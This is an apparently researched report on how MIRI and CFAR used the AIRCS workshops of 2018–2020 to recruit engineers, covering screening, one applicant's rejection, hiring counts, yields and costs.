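# AIRCS workshops as MIRI's hiring pipeline for engineers and researchers

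## Why MIRI set out to hire engineers in 2017 and 2018

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was a series of free residential workshops on the dangers of advanced AI, meant mainly for programmers. Two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran it together from February 2018 to early 2020. MIRI, in Berkeley, California, did mathematical and software research in those years on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. CFAR teaches reasoning techniques. Its president, Anna Salamon, also sat on MIRI's board and helped run some of MIRI's recruiting events.

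A workshop lasted four days according to MIRI's web page for the series, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, or four and a half according to other MIRI posts. The organisers paid all participants' costs, including lodging and travel from anywhere in the world. They drove everyone two hours from MIRI's office to CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast. CFAR (2019) described the curriculum as roughly half reasoning techniques and half material on alignment. It said the workshops were meant to "recruit and train programmers for roles doing technical alignment research", primarily for the benefit of MIRI's own research programmes.

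MIRI had not always wanted programmers, and the workshops make little sense without the change of plan that came before them.

### From mathematicians to programmers

Since 2014 one of MIRI's main programmes had been Agent Foundations, mathematical work on how to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and must also reason about itself. Few people could contribute to this work. Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with the help of an unusual kind of mathematician, and that it had needed new hires to share its research taste very closely.

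MIRI's senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level, might arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI gave the first public sign of a change in the spring of 2017, in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). It announced some "very preliminary and exploratory" new research, which it would keep private at least until late that year, and said that it was hiring software engineers to build and test ideas related to machine learning.

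MIRI began with interns, offering them two or three months of work at below-market pay in a 2017 job advertisement, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*. The work included tasks such as replicating recent machine learning papers. MIRI told applicants that it meant to try out many more people than it would keep, and that internships were a good way to get to know people and assess them for jobs. In December 2017, MIRI added a note that it was now putting less emphasis on interns and wanted skilled engineers who could work full time.

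Soares gave the fullest public account of the research these engineers were to join. Like Agent Foundations, it aimed at what he called "deconfusion", which he explained as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly and accidentally talking nonsense. The difference was that MIRI would now write software to test its intuitions, and infrastructure to let it repeat such tests quickly. He published three themes:

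- New low-level foundations for optimisation, transparent and alignable from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which developers train neural networks.
- Parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without going back to the hand-written symbolic AI of earlier decades.
- Experiments on some alignment problems deeper than those that anyone had yet put into a computer environment.

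MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language in which programs are built from mathematical functions and the compiler checks them extensively before they run. Its researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind these checks.

Soares argued for hiring engineers because progress in the new work was "more scalable in researcher hours". MIRI believed that it could turn the labour of excellent engineers from many backgrounds into research progress, and that it now understood the research area well enough to relax its demands on research taste. He also promised the kind of clear feedback programmers are used to, such as whether code passes the type checker. This would plausibly widen the pool of candidates, since newcomers with such feedback depend less on a senior colleague's sense of what counts as progress.

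The hiring drive depended on MIRI's belief that good engineers could speed up the research, a belief that nobody outside MIRI could check. Soares wrote that MIRI would not distribute the technical details any time soon, and he conceded that the case for the work rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

The choice of language shaped whom MIRI approached. In November 2018 it hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who maintained a large share of the libraries around the language's core. Announcing the hire, MIRI (2018) wrote that the new research especially suited the skills of functional programmers (people who work in languages like Haskell), that it had room for many programmers, and that the announcement should "double as a hiring pitch". Part of Kmett's job was to help the research team grow. His own project, a language and tools for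 writing complex programs with known properties, lay outside the new directions, and MIRI did not count it as core research. Shlegeris, the MIRI researcher who handled much of the recruiting, wrote in November 2019 that learning Haskell would help a candidate but that MIRI also hired people who knew none.

### The goal of ten hires

In its December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI (2017) set the goal of hiring "around ten new research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers". MIRI counts both engineers and researchers as research staff. It had earlier planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and stay at that size. It now expected to grow beyond that, and wrote that the amount of extra money it could use was roughly linear in the number of research staff it added.

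If the hiring drive succeeded, MIRI expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, up from an estimated $1.9 million in 2017. It called these figures highly uncertain, mostly because it did not know how fast it could find people. The full plan would roughly double the research staff over the two years. Donations of $850,000 during the fundraiser would pay for that plan, and $1.25 million would allow faster hiring or higher salaries. The fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million.

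MIRI acknowledged that hiring would not be simple, but it thought top software engineers who could implement other people's experiments would be easier to find than the highly independent pure researchers it had sought before. Its two main criteria were programming ability and "value alignment", which presumably meant sharing MIRI's aims. It had already hired two engineers, Jesse Liptrap from Google and Nick Tarleton from the search startup Quixey. MIRI also stopped offering below-market pay and was willing to give strong applicants whatever salary they needed to work there.

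In its 2017 post, MIRI said it wanted engineers, "particularly ones with machine learning experience". A year later it told applicants that they needed no machine learning background, which fits a programme that had set out to find alternatives to the standard methods of machine learning.

### Recruiting for private research

The privacy that MIRI had announced as a temporary measure in 2017 became general policy in 2018. Under what Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

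One of his reasons was the risk that alignment research might help people build more powerful AI. He could not tell in advance what sort of insight MIRI would reach. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which puts guaranteed bounds on the error in a calculation but doesn't make it faster, and which anyone could safely publish. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering methods that can. It might take years to see where an insight would lead, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

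He also gave more practical reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and did them little good. Researchers who expected to publish avoided whole areas of thought in case an idea there proved dangerous. They reported thinking more freely when MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. Soares offered no measure of this beyond the impressions of participants, including his own.

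Soares then listed five drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. The first was that MIRI would "have a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers", because an organisation that shares less has fewer chances to try out collaborations and notice which ones work. The others were slower progress for researchers elsewhere, less scientific feedback, more difficulty in raising money, and the difficulty of keeping secrets. He promised that MIRI would work hard to offset some of the loss only for the first. The next part of the post, which he said would discuss how, was an appeal to applicants that listed AIRCS among the routes they could take.

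Soares did not explain how a workshop would make up for unpublished research, but one can infer that several days in the same house would probably serve some of the purposes of open collaboration. For Agent Foundations roles, MIRI's fundraising post of November 2018 advised people to work on alignment problems in public on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or in local groups, and explained that MIRI generally hired from among those it had come to know that way or through visits and events (MIRI 2018). Engineers could not do the same for the new directions because there were no published problems to work on, so MIRI had to arrange conversations itself to see how they thought about alignment. Candidates also could not read the work they would be joining, and Soares recommended the workshops to them as a way to get a sense of MIRI's culture.

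Other statements by the people involved support this reading but don't confirm it, since none of them tied MIRI's wish to know candidates well to the secrecy. In a September update, MIRI (2018) described invite-only workshops for "potential future hires who have strong engineering backgrounds" and reported that they had been very useful for getting to know candidates. CFAR listed "greater familiarity with candidates" among the benefits to MIRI and hoped that it would raise the average quality of hires. Shlegeris wrote that MIRI often wanted to know people fairly well before offering them a job. The dates are compatible with the inference. When the first workshop was held, nine months before Soares explained the policy, MIRI had already been keeping its exploratory work private for most of a year.

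### The appeal of November 2018

Soares's update ended with a job advertisement. MIRI wanted people who "natively think in math or code", took the problem of becoming less confused about alignment seriously, and were generally capable, with at least "high-end Google programmer levels of capability". Applicants did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning, research experience or a one-in-a-million test score, but they had to live near Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting. Soares added that salaries were more flexible than people supposed, and that MIRI would be "a pretty terrible deal" for anyone who only wanted a job.

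He described several ways in:

- A conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who answered questions, ran interviews and could sometimes help a skilled programmer take paid time off to retrain.
- A conversation with someone else at MIRI whom the applicant already knew, such as Salamon or Blake Borgeson, a board member who helped with technical recruiting.
- An AIRCS workshop, for which people could apply or nominate a friend.
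- The summer fellows programme or an internship, which suited mathematicians interested in Agent Foundations better than programmers.
- An ordinary job application.

The list doesn't present AIRCS as the main route to a job at MIRI. It seems to have become so within about a year, since MIRI (2019) wrote in its next fundraising post that its hires and job trials typically came from the workshops. In 2018 the workshops were already open only to people whom Shlegeris "arbitrarily deems" to be probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. Yet Soares also wrote that their scope was wider than hiring for MIRI. He described the basic idea as gathering very capable computer scientists and having them try to understand AI risk, and said they would pick up useful thinking tools whether or not they wanted a job.

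This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same post, where Soares said that MIRI's focus was not on "influence, persuasion, or field-building" and that it was "simply and only" trying to make research progress, since many others already did outreach and MIRI was better at research. A free workshop that brings outsiders to think about AI risk, some of whom will go and work elsewhere, is field-building in the usual sense. MIRI came close to saying so in its September update, which gave the purpose of its programmes that year as meeting its hiring goals and, more generally, increasing the number of people doing alignment research. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) likewise listed among the workshops' aims helping participants work out "whether and how to contribute", and finding out in the process whether they might want to join MIRI or another group.

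The two positions are easier to reconcile if the workshops were mainly for recruitment and the benefit to other groups was a welcome by-product. CFAR described them in roughly this way. The admission rule also suggests it, because a programme meant mainly to enlarge the field would have little reason to use MIRI's hiring bar as its threshold. But Soares also recommended the workshops to readers who found MIRI's outlook strange and wanted to see whether it would come to make sense to them, so for those readers at least, persuasion was part of what the workshops offered.

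Within days, MIRI published a fundraising post that quoted Soares's description of the people it wanted, including the hiring bar. MIRI told supporters that it was now recruiting from a much wider pool of engineers and computer scientists and hoped to add many more of them. Shlegeris said that month that MIRI would hire dozens of engineers if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the following year.

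Money was less of an obstacle than before. MIRI reported that donors had given significantly more than it expected in late 2017 and into 2018, and that it had used the surplus to recruit more broadly, which put it on course to spend in 2018 what it had planned to spend in 2019. The first example it gave was the AIRCS workshops, on which it had spent more, holding eight in 2018 and planning more for 2019. It had also become more willing to pay competitive salaries for senior people like Kmett, and had run a larger summer internship programme than it otherwise would have.

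## How applicants were screened, tested and observed at a workshop

Most candidates for engineering jobs at MIRI dealt with Buck Shlegeris, probably more than once. In *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (November 2019), he said he divided his time about equally between technical research and recruitment or outreach. He handled admissions to the AIRCS workshops, taught classes and led discussions on AI risk there, and conducted most of the technical interviews for engineering roles. When MIRI announced his hiring, it noted that he had been the first employee of Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers. MIRI's applicants started with a Triplebyte quiz.

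In the only case whose outcome is public, he consulted colleagues before rejecting the candidate.

### Who came and how the days ran

MIRI recruited participants largely from communities whose style of thinking it considered suited to AI safety, such as functional programmers. Shlegeris called the workshops "slightly badly named" because he also admitted technical people who were not computer scientists. Arthur Milchior, a French logician who attended as a job applicant, found that most of the others were computer scientists and most of the rest mathematicians. One was writing a doctorate related to AI safety, while some knew nothing about the subject and had come out of curiosity. Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer, attended eight to ten workshops in roughly his first 16 months with MIRI, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI safety worked with functional programmers.

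A CFAR staff member said the workshops usually had about 15 participants, compared with 23 at a one-off CFAR workshop for machine learning people in 2016, and that the smaller size left more time for one-to-one conversation. Milchior remembered about 20 at his. Sessions lasted about 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks. Staff repeated each class for a half, a third or a quarter of the participants at a time, and reshuffled the groups so that everyone met everyone else. On some evenings participants taught one another. Milchior recalled a lecture on category theory and quantum circuits, and some Haskell programming. He found the small talk was often far more technical than the classes.

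The AI half of the programme covered forecasting, different researchers' views on what the technical problems are, and possible research paths. In one session Shlegeris compared the computation done by brains with that available to machines. As Milchior recalled it, the comparison implied that existing supercomputers should already be able to simulate a human being, and that later ones should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life. Shlegeris then asked the group what was wrong with the argument. He often asked such questions, and Milchior took them as a way to find out how people think.

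The other half taught CFAR's reasoning techniques. One was "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a belief on which both their opinions depend. Participants practised on a question about AI or a problem from their own lives. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president, described another class, on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can state and check piece by piece, and tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Some participants dismissed their hunches altogether, which she thought fatal to early research, and others treated hunches as established facts. She wanted to prevent both errors because she thought original thinking about AI safety needed people who could develop a hunch without mistaking it for knowledge.

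The most unusual activity was circling, a guided group conversation in which people say what they are feeling at that moment and what they believe others are feeling. One person might say that another seems defensive, and the other might reply that the feeling is closer to righteousness. Adam Scholl of CFAR said the organisation, which was for scientifically minded people, had taken up circling because many promising people seemed bad at sensing what others felt. This worried CFAR because early research intuitions also seem to exist before anyone can put them into words. He conceded that CFAR had for a time employed a few people who valued circling mainly for its own sake and sometimes talked about it in ways that struck him as unhealthy for clear thinking. Milchior's workshop held small-group circles on the first two days and a long circle for everybody on the third. One participant asked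 why they were spending time on this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. A former member of the workshop staff later estimated that circling took up about a quarter of the content. If so, and if it counted towards the half of the workshop spent on reasoning, it took about as much time as all the other reasoning techniques together.

### One application from quiz to rejection

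Milchior applied in 2019 after seeing a post in which Shlegeris encouraged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to try for a job at MIRI. He was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory who sometimes programmed, and he wanted an internship. He later published an account of what followed:

1. He took the Triplebyte quiz, which he found extremely easy.
2. A MIRI researcher talked with him for an hour about his background, how he had heard of MIRI and why he wanted to work there.
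3. In a second one-hour call he answered questions on computer science, programming and theory and did a short programming exercise. He got some answers wrong, including one about Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.
4. MIRI invited him to AIRCS and also set him a programming task of 14 hours, spread over two days, for which it paid him.
5. He attended the workshop about a month later.
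6. About half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI did not want to go ahead with him "right now".

The pay surprised him because two hours of work paid more than a French doctoral student earns in a day, and at home he had spent hundreds of euros traveling to interviews. Shlegeris replied that paying for trial work was good practice, and that the rate was below what a software contractor in the San Francisco area would charge.

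Milchior's experience may not have been the standard sequence, though the former staff member also believed that all or most participants had a technical interview before their invitation. *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021) describes a second applicant, who took the same quiz in February 2020 and got a particularly good result, according to Triplebyte. Shlegeris declined to interview this applicant without giving a reason, but sent a list of ways to impress him. The applicant worked through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs. Shlegeris said he was impressed and would be in touch about next steps, but MIRI stopped hiring because of the pandemic before any took place. So a strong quiz result did not guarantee an interview, but applicants could still impress Shlegeris in other ways. He described MIRI's hiring decisions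 as extremely flexible and made case by case.

### What the workshop added to a coding test

Milchior could not see why MIRI had invited him before it knew the result of the programming task, since waiting would have been cheaper. He wondered whether MIRI had already rejected him after the task and let him come anyway because it wanted people to attend.

According to Shlegeris's reply, he had thought it very likely that Milchior would do well on the task, and Milchior did. But his best guess before the workshop was that Milchior would not be a good fit straight away, because he had too little background in AI safety. Bringing him to AIRCS was a gamble on a clever programmer. Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop "made the difference" to whether MIRI wanted to make an offer at that point, and said it persuaded him that his guess had been right. He added that he hoped Milchior would stay in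 touch.

The workshop therefore tested something that code could not show, though neither man said exactly what it was. Milchior had told MIRI in his first call that he had only skimmed its writings and was not convinced that the danger was serious. He said the same repeatedly at the workshop, and found most of the talks too abstract to say anything concrete about. A MIRI staff member told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. He concluded that MIRI had learned nothing new about him, and was puzzled that it had considered him at all. But MIRI did learn how he responded to four days of argument and conversation on the subject. The gamble was probably that a candidate with little background might catch up quickly or become absorbed in the problem.

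Milchior's technical ability seems to have played no part in his rejection. Kmett wrote that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed then, and that he was sorry the recruitment had failed. Another commenter, who had attended an earlier CFAR workshop on AI, thought Milchior had understood the arguments rather well and had simply paid more attention to detail than most. If so, MIRI mistook scepticism for ignorance. The exchange does not settle this, because Shlegeris cited a lack of background without saying how he had distinguished it from disagreement.

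Soares's 2018 appeal had asked applicants to take the alignment problem seriously but had not asked for a research background. Yet a lack of background in AI safety was the deciding weakness for Milchior, who learned this only from the reply to his post. He answered that it would have helped him to know beforehand. He had supposed that MIRI might be looking for developers who would get on well with its staff and could teach themselves the rest.

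### Speaking openly in front of an employer

Milchior objected mainly to the workshop's combining teaching with assessment. In the circles, he was supposed to be honest about his feelings while MIRI was considering him for an internship. In the reasoning classes, he was supposed to work on a personal problem, and one of his biggest was that he had no salary. The instructor helping him with it might later give an opinion on whether to hire him. On the last day, the staff asked him to fill in a feedback form about the workshop, so he was reviewing part of his own job interview before he knew the result.

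When he first raised the matter, someone from MIRI told him to treat the workshop as a place to socialise and perhaps make contacts, not as an interview. He believed that the staff meant this and that nobody was taking notes on him. The former staff member, writing in 2025, instead described the workshops as part of an extended interview, in which staff and participants assessed each other and newcomers absorbed some of MIRI's culture. An instructor might spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then, at a staff meeting, agree fairly quickly that the person had not made the cut. The writer said that this could feel callous. The staff knew of the tension and discussed it, and the writer thought they handled it well on the whole and knew of no participant whom they had exploited or treated badly.

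Shlegeris accepted the central complaint but disputed some of the details. He called the situation awkward, wished he knew how to do it better, and said his main strategy was to be as open with applicants as he could. He wrote that being asked for as much honesty as possible was a poor description of circling, though he was sorry Milchior had experienced it that way. Milchior had suggested warning candidates that parts of the workshop would be uncomfortable. Shlegeris thought he already did this, and Milchior allowed that he might have forgotten. Milchior had also guessed that MIRI held back its decision for fear that a disappointed candidate would damage the house. Shlegeris answered that he had needed to talk to his colleagues first.

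Salamon's main correction was that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI. She counted it as a good outcome if someone went to another safety organisation, came back to several workshops over months or years, or found that the field did not suit them. Milchior replied that he had said as much. The former staff member called the workshops "explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI" and thought that the website had said so. MIRI's blog posts did say so, but its page for the series gives the goal as discussion and thinking tools and doesn't mention jobs. A programmer who read only that page could easily have missed the recruiting purpose. Milchior knew about it, since he was there because MIRI wanted to meet him before deciding on his application.

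Salamon also denied giving participants a rule against discussing AI safety with people who had not asked to hear about it. She said she usually followed such a rule herself and had been describing her own caution. Another speaker corrected Milchior's summary of a talk on simulating a worm's nervous system, and Milchior admitted he was alarmed at how much he had got wrong. His reports of what people said therefore deserve less trust than his account of the steps applicants went through, which Shlegeris did not dispute in his point-by-point response to the post.

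Ben Pace, who worked on the website LessWrong, thought Milchior had felt the strain more than the typical participant. He said that the same thing happened at many social gatherings around organisations in the field, and that he did not know what to do about it. His impression of the typical participant is hard to check. Milchior pointed out that the first commenters all worked for LessWrong, MIRI or CFAR, while he had written for future applicants.

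In 2025 Duncan Sabien, a former CFAR employee, made a harsher criticism. He wrote that some CFAR staff had put their own agendas, often undeclared, ahead of participants' interests. He was writing about CFAR's workshops in general and felt unable to give details. Salamon disagreed and said she had generally told the participant when she had an aim such as recruiting for AI safety.

The arrangement may have harmed the assessment as well as the candidate. When Shlegeris asked what was wrong with his argument about computing power, Milchior mentioned that a simulation would need an environment as well as brains. He withheld his real objection, that no program works until somebody has made a precise effort to build it, partly because he thought it would not help him get the job. He had also come partly to find out why MIRI wanted developers and what he would do there, but he never asked, because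 by then the question seemed to him in bad taste. A staff member did tell him that he could contribute to alignment in general by reading the AI Alignment Forum and writing down any ideas he had. Most of MIRI's research was private, so a fuller answer about the job may not have been available. Shlegeris's reply did not address the point.

### Internships, trials and the route for mathematicians

For many candidates, the workshop led at best to another test. Shlegeris wrote that he had come to think it was worth taking more time before making full-time offers, by giving people internships or trials first, so that he could be more confident they would do well where researchers largely directed themselves. A 14-hour task with a set goal could provide little evidence of this, and four days of conversation only slightly more.

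MIRI said that more competitive wages in 2018 helped it attract interns with engineering skills, who had other opportunities. It hosted nine research interns that year, for an average of about two and a half months. Some trials were longer, and MIRI (2019) counted one person on a six-month trial among its research staff. Salamon, replying to *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, also said that MIRI had often used in-person internships to get people started.

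Some people were hired faster. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had spent two years as an engineer at the self-driving car company Cruise Automation, attended a workshop in 2018. He was on MIRI's research staff by that September, at most seven months after the workshop series began. MIRI said the workshop eventually led to his hiring but did not describe the steps in between.

Mathematicians had a separate route, a summer fellows programme that MIRI also ran with CFAR. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* described how the two programmes differed in 2019. The summer programme ran once a year for two weeks, while AIRCS ran for about five days every two months or so. The summer programme leaned more towards mathematics and people interested in the problems of Agent Foundations. Its admissions process was more like that of a university course, with applications closing at the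 end of March, interviews with finalists in the first half of April, and decisions the same month. MIRI reported that more than 170 people had applied for 30 places in 2018, and that year's six summer interns also attended.

The fellows also learned reasoning techniques from CFAR, but they then spent several days working on open research questions alongside MIRI's staff, and in 2018 many of them published their findings. MIRI could watch these candidates attempt the kind of research it would hire them for, whereas it usually had to wait for the internship to see an engineer do the kind of work the job involved.

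## How many attendees MIRI and other groups had hired by the end of 2019

By December 2019, nearly two years after the first AIRCS workshop, MIRI had hired six people who had attended one, according to CFAR's year-end report (CFAR, 2019). CFAR also reported that twelve attendees had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research at MIRI or other organizations, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the research nonprofit Ought and OpenAI's alignment team.

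MIRI and CFAR had both published earlier counts, using a different definition each time. In May 2019 MIRI reported on people who attended in 2018, and in an August newsletter CFAR (2019) counted full-time jobs anywhere in AI safety.

| Reported | Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | MIRI | People from the eight workshops of 2018 who had joined MIRI full time | 1 |
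| May 2019 | MIRI | People from the 2018 workshops who took internships at MIRI | 4 |
| May 2019 | MIRI | People from the 2018 workshops with good prospects of joining MIRI within a year | About 10 |
| August 2019 | CFAR | Alumni since February 2018 with new full-time jobs in AI safety, at any organisation | 8, of whom roughly half said AIRCS had played a substantial role |
| December 2019 | CFAR | AIRCS graduates whom MIRI had hired | 6 |
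| December 2019 | CFAR | AIRCS graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, at any organisation | 12 |
| December 2019 | CFAR | Those of the twelve for whom CFAR thought AIRCS had played a causal role | 9 |
| December 2019 | CFAR | Those of the twelve who had since left and no longer worked as alignment researchers | 3 |

CFAR's counts of eight in August and twelve in December covered different things, so the increase can't be read as four new hires in the autumn. The August count left out several alumni in internships, whom CFAR mentioned separately and would have included in December. Jobs and internships together may already have come to about a dozen by the summer. The December count was narrower in one respect, since it covered only technical research.

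Of the three people who had left, two had been interns, whose positions were temporary, and the third had left a full-time job. CFAR thought some of them might return to similar work.

### Workshop hires and MIRI's total growth

MIRI aimed to add ten research staff in the two years to the end of 2019. In its November 2018 fundraising post, MIRI (2018) reported that it had added two and still considered ten "doable (though ambitious)". By May 2019 it had added three and thought it would most likely reach six to eight by the end of the year. It reached eight that December. A ninth, Seraphina Nix, was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20.

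MIRI's eight hires were at the top of its revised range and two short of its goal. MIRI told donors that their support had helped it double the team, but if nobody had left in the meantime, its figures imply growth from about 11 people to 19, an increase of about three quarters.

Not all eight hires came through the workshops, as MIRI's total includes everyone who joined its research staff by any route. The three hires in 2018 were Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Edward Kmett, but MIRI counted only one full-time hire among that year's workshop participants. This was presumably Weinstein-Raun, since MIRI said a workshop had led to his hiring. Payor and Kmett evidently came another way, although Kmett later attended many workshops as a member of staff.

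Subtracting those two from the eight leaves six, the same as CFAR's count of graduates at MIRI. These may be the same six people, but neither organisation named them, so the match could be a coincidence. CFAR didn't say whether all six of its graduates were research staff, or whether it counted anyone who had accepted an offer but not yet started. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, had already been a research intern there. Even if he had attended a workshop, the internship might have mattered more to his hiring.

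MIRI said that its hires and job trials "typically" came from AIRCS, which allows for exceptions and is consistent with a proportion of about six in eight. In that statement, MIRI did not say whether it had first met these people at a workshop or already knew them.

In May, MIRI reported that about ten people from the 2018 workshops might well join within a year. By December it had hired at most five more graduates of the 2018 and 2019 workshops combined, so at least half of the ten had not joined. Some may still have had time to join, if MIRI was counting the year from its report.

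MIRI also recruited staff through internships, which overlapped with the workshops. By May 2019 it wanted to hire three of its nine research interns from 2018 and had made formal offers to two. It didn't say how many of the nine had attended a workshop.

### Why Shlegeris hired half as many engineers as he expected

In November 2018, Shlegeris forecast that MIRI would hire about ten engineers within a year. A year later, someone who could find only two new engineers, Kmett and Payor, asked him what had happened. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had hired about five, some of whom it had yet to announce, and that he had been off by a factor of two. These five are not in addition to MIRI's eight hires, which covered two years and included both researchers and engineers.

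He gave several reasons, speaking for himself and not for MIRI. Since he began recruiting in late 2017, he had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical skill, because fairly small differences in competence led to fairly large differences in output. The work involved very abstract questions in computer science and software engineering. MIRI's programmers also used difficult Haskell abstractions, which helped people who understood them write correct code quickly but hindered people who had trouble learning them.

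MIRI's flat management also made hiring harder. Engineers had to decide for themselves much of what to work on and how, so they needed to understand all of MIRI's work well and know where their part fitted in. Shlegeris thought it plausible that with more management capacity MIRI could hire people who were great engineers in many ways but lacked some of the specific strengths it required at the time. He had also become more selective about culture fit.

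The last reason was that internships and trials now often came before a full-time offer, so hires lagged behind the number of candidates he was reasonably excited about.

Delay only postpones hires, but the other reasons mean that MIRI could use fewer people at all, and they fit poorly with Soares's argument that more engineers would speed up the research. If an engineer had to understand the whole programme and direct their own work within it, the research was harder to scale than his argument suggests, at least until MIRI had more managers. Shlegeris did not blame a shortage of applicants, which the questioner had offered as a possible explanation. He did worry that many people who would suit MIRI did not realise it, and he asked readers not to let his answer put them off applying.

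### A rough yield

Neither organisation seems to have published total attendance, but it can be estimated. MIRI reported eight workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019. A CFAR staff member, commenting on Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, put the usual size at about 15 participants, which would make about 240 places. Six hires by MIRI would then be 2.5% of places, and twelve jobs or internships at any organisation would be 5%.

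| Assumption | Places or people | Six MIRI hires | Twelve jobs or internships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 workshops of 15 | 240 places | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 18 workshops of 15 | 270 places | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 16 workshops of 20 | 320 places | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| 16 workshops of 15, with a quarter of places going to people who had attended before | 180 people | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The alternatives in the table come from small conflicts in the evidence. The same CFAR staff member put the pace at about nine workshops a year, and Milchior remembered about 20 people at his workshop. Some people certainly came more than once, since CFAR held a workshop for alumni in the summer of 2019. The number is unknown, so the figure of one quarter in the last row is only an illustration.

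The eventual hiring rate from the workshops already held was probably higher than any of these figures. People who attended in the autumn of 2019 had little time to find a job by December, and CFAR said that similar programmes had often taken a couple of years to have an effect. If all six of MIRI's hires attended in 2018, when there were about 120 places, the rate for that year would be 5%.

These figures don't give a job applicant's success rate, because some participants weren't looking for work at MIRI and MIRI had rejected some applicants before they reached a workshop. But 2.5% looks low given the 2018 rule of admitting only people who were probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. If Shlegeris followed that rule, MIRI did not hire the great majority of people who had seemed good enough technically. By his account, this was partly because the bar rose and he began to give other qualities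 more weight. Some participants may also not have wanted the job. MIRI didn't publish the number of declined offers, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

### What the recruiting cost

MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, about $950,000 more than it had projected at the end of 2017. It attributed the increase mainly to recruitment and to its new office:

- Internships took about $170,000 of the extra money.
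- Two grants for people retraining in alignment cost $54,000. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit.
- Securing, renovating and filling out the office cost about $300,000.
- AIRCS took most of the remaining extra money for programmes, but MIRI gave no amount.

Subtracting the three known sums leaves about $430,000, which would also have to cover higher legal costs for staff visas and small overruns elsewhere. This is a rough upper limit on MIRI's unplanned spending on the workshops, provided that no other part of the budget cost less than projected. The workshops' full cost could be higher, since the original projection may already have included some money for them.

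MIRI's tax return for 2018, available through Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, narrows this down only a little. MIRI reported $273,568 for conferences and meetings. That would be about $34,000 for each of the eight AIRCS workshops if MIRI had spent it all on them, but it also ran other events that year, including the summer fellows programme. It reported only $14,972 for travel, or about $125 for each AIRCS place, so it probably entered most of the participants' air fares under another heading. It could have entered payments to CFAR or to outside staff under yet another.

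CFAR contributed mainly labour, giving roughly a third of its staff time to AIRCS since 2018. Including the summer fellows programme, about half of its workshop output over the two years went to recruiting and training people for technical safety research. CFAR put no price on this time, but it said its staff were under strain because they spent about a third of their working days at workshops of all kinds and had little time left to get better at their jobs. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left since CFAR began, five reported burnout as a substantial reason.

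Even less information is available for 2019. MIRI's total budget rose to about $6 million, most of it for salaries, but MIRI did not say how much went to the workshops. Calculating a cost per hire would require a workshop budget from both organisations, and neither seems to have published one. Even with those budgets, dividing the total by MIRI's six hires would ignore anything the workshops did for other employers.

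### How far the workshops caused the outcomes

In August, roughly half of the eight alumni in new jobs said that AIRCS had played a substantial role. In December, CFAR judged that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial" causal role in nine cases out of twelve. The December proportion is higher, but it used a lower standard and relied on CFAR's judgement rather than the alumni's own reports. The August figure is probably the better guide to how often a workshop was important to someone's decision, though it is based on very few people.

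CFAR wrote that counterfactuals were hard to estimate even in the clearest cases, and that neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting how things would have gone if they had never met CFAR. Yet earlier in the same report it had given "counterfactual additional researchers" as an example of its measurable impact. If CFAR could not confidently estimate the counterfactual for one person, it could hardly have measured the number of additional researchers. It promised more detail on the estimates in "2019 Impact Data", which does not appear to be publicly available.

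Milchior's application shows why attendance is weak evidence. MIRI invited him to AIRCS when he was already well into its application process. If MIRI had hired him, he would have counted as an AIRCS graduate at MIRI, although he had set out to work there months earlier. The workshop would still have affected the result, because Shlegeris used it to decide, but it would have helped MIRI choose an existing candidate rather than brought a new person into the field. CFAR's nine cases may include both kinds of effect.

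The count could also be too low. Some people may have changed their plans because of a workshop without telling anyone, or taken jobs after December 2019. In its report, CFAR guessed that about half of its total impact came from effects other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk and useful social connections. It admitted that the evidence for these effects was harder for others to assess.

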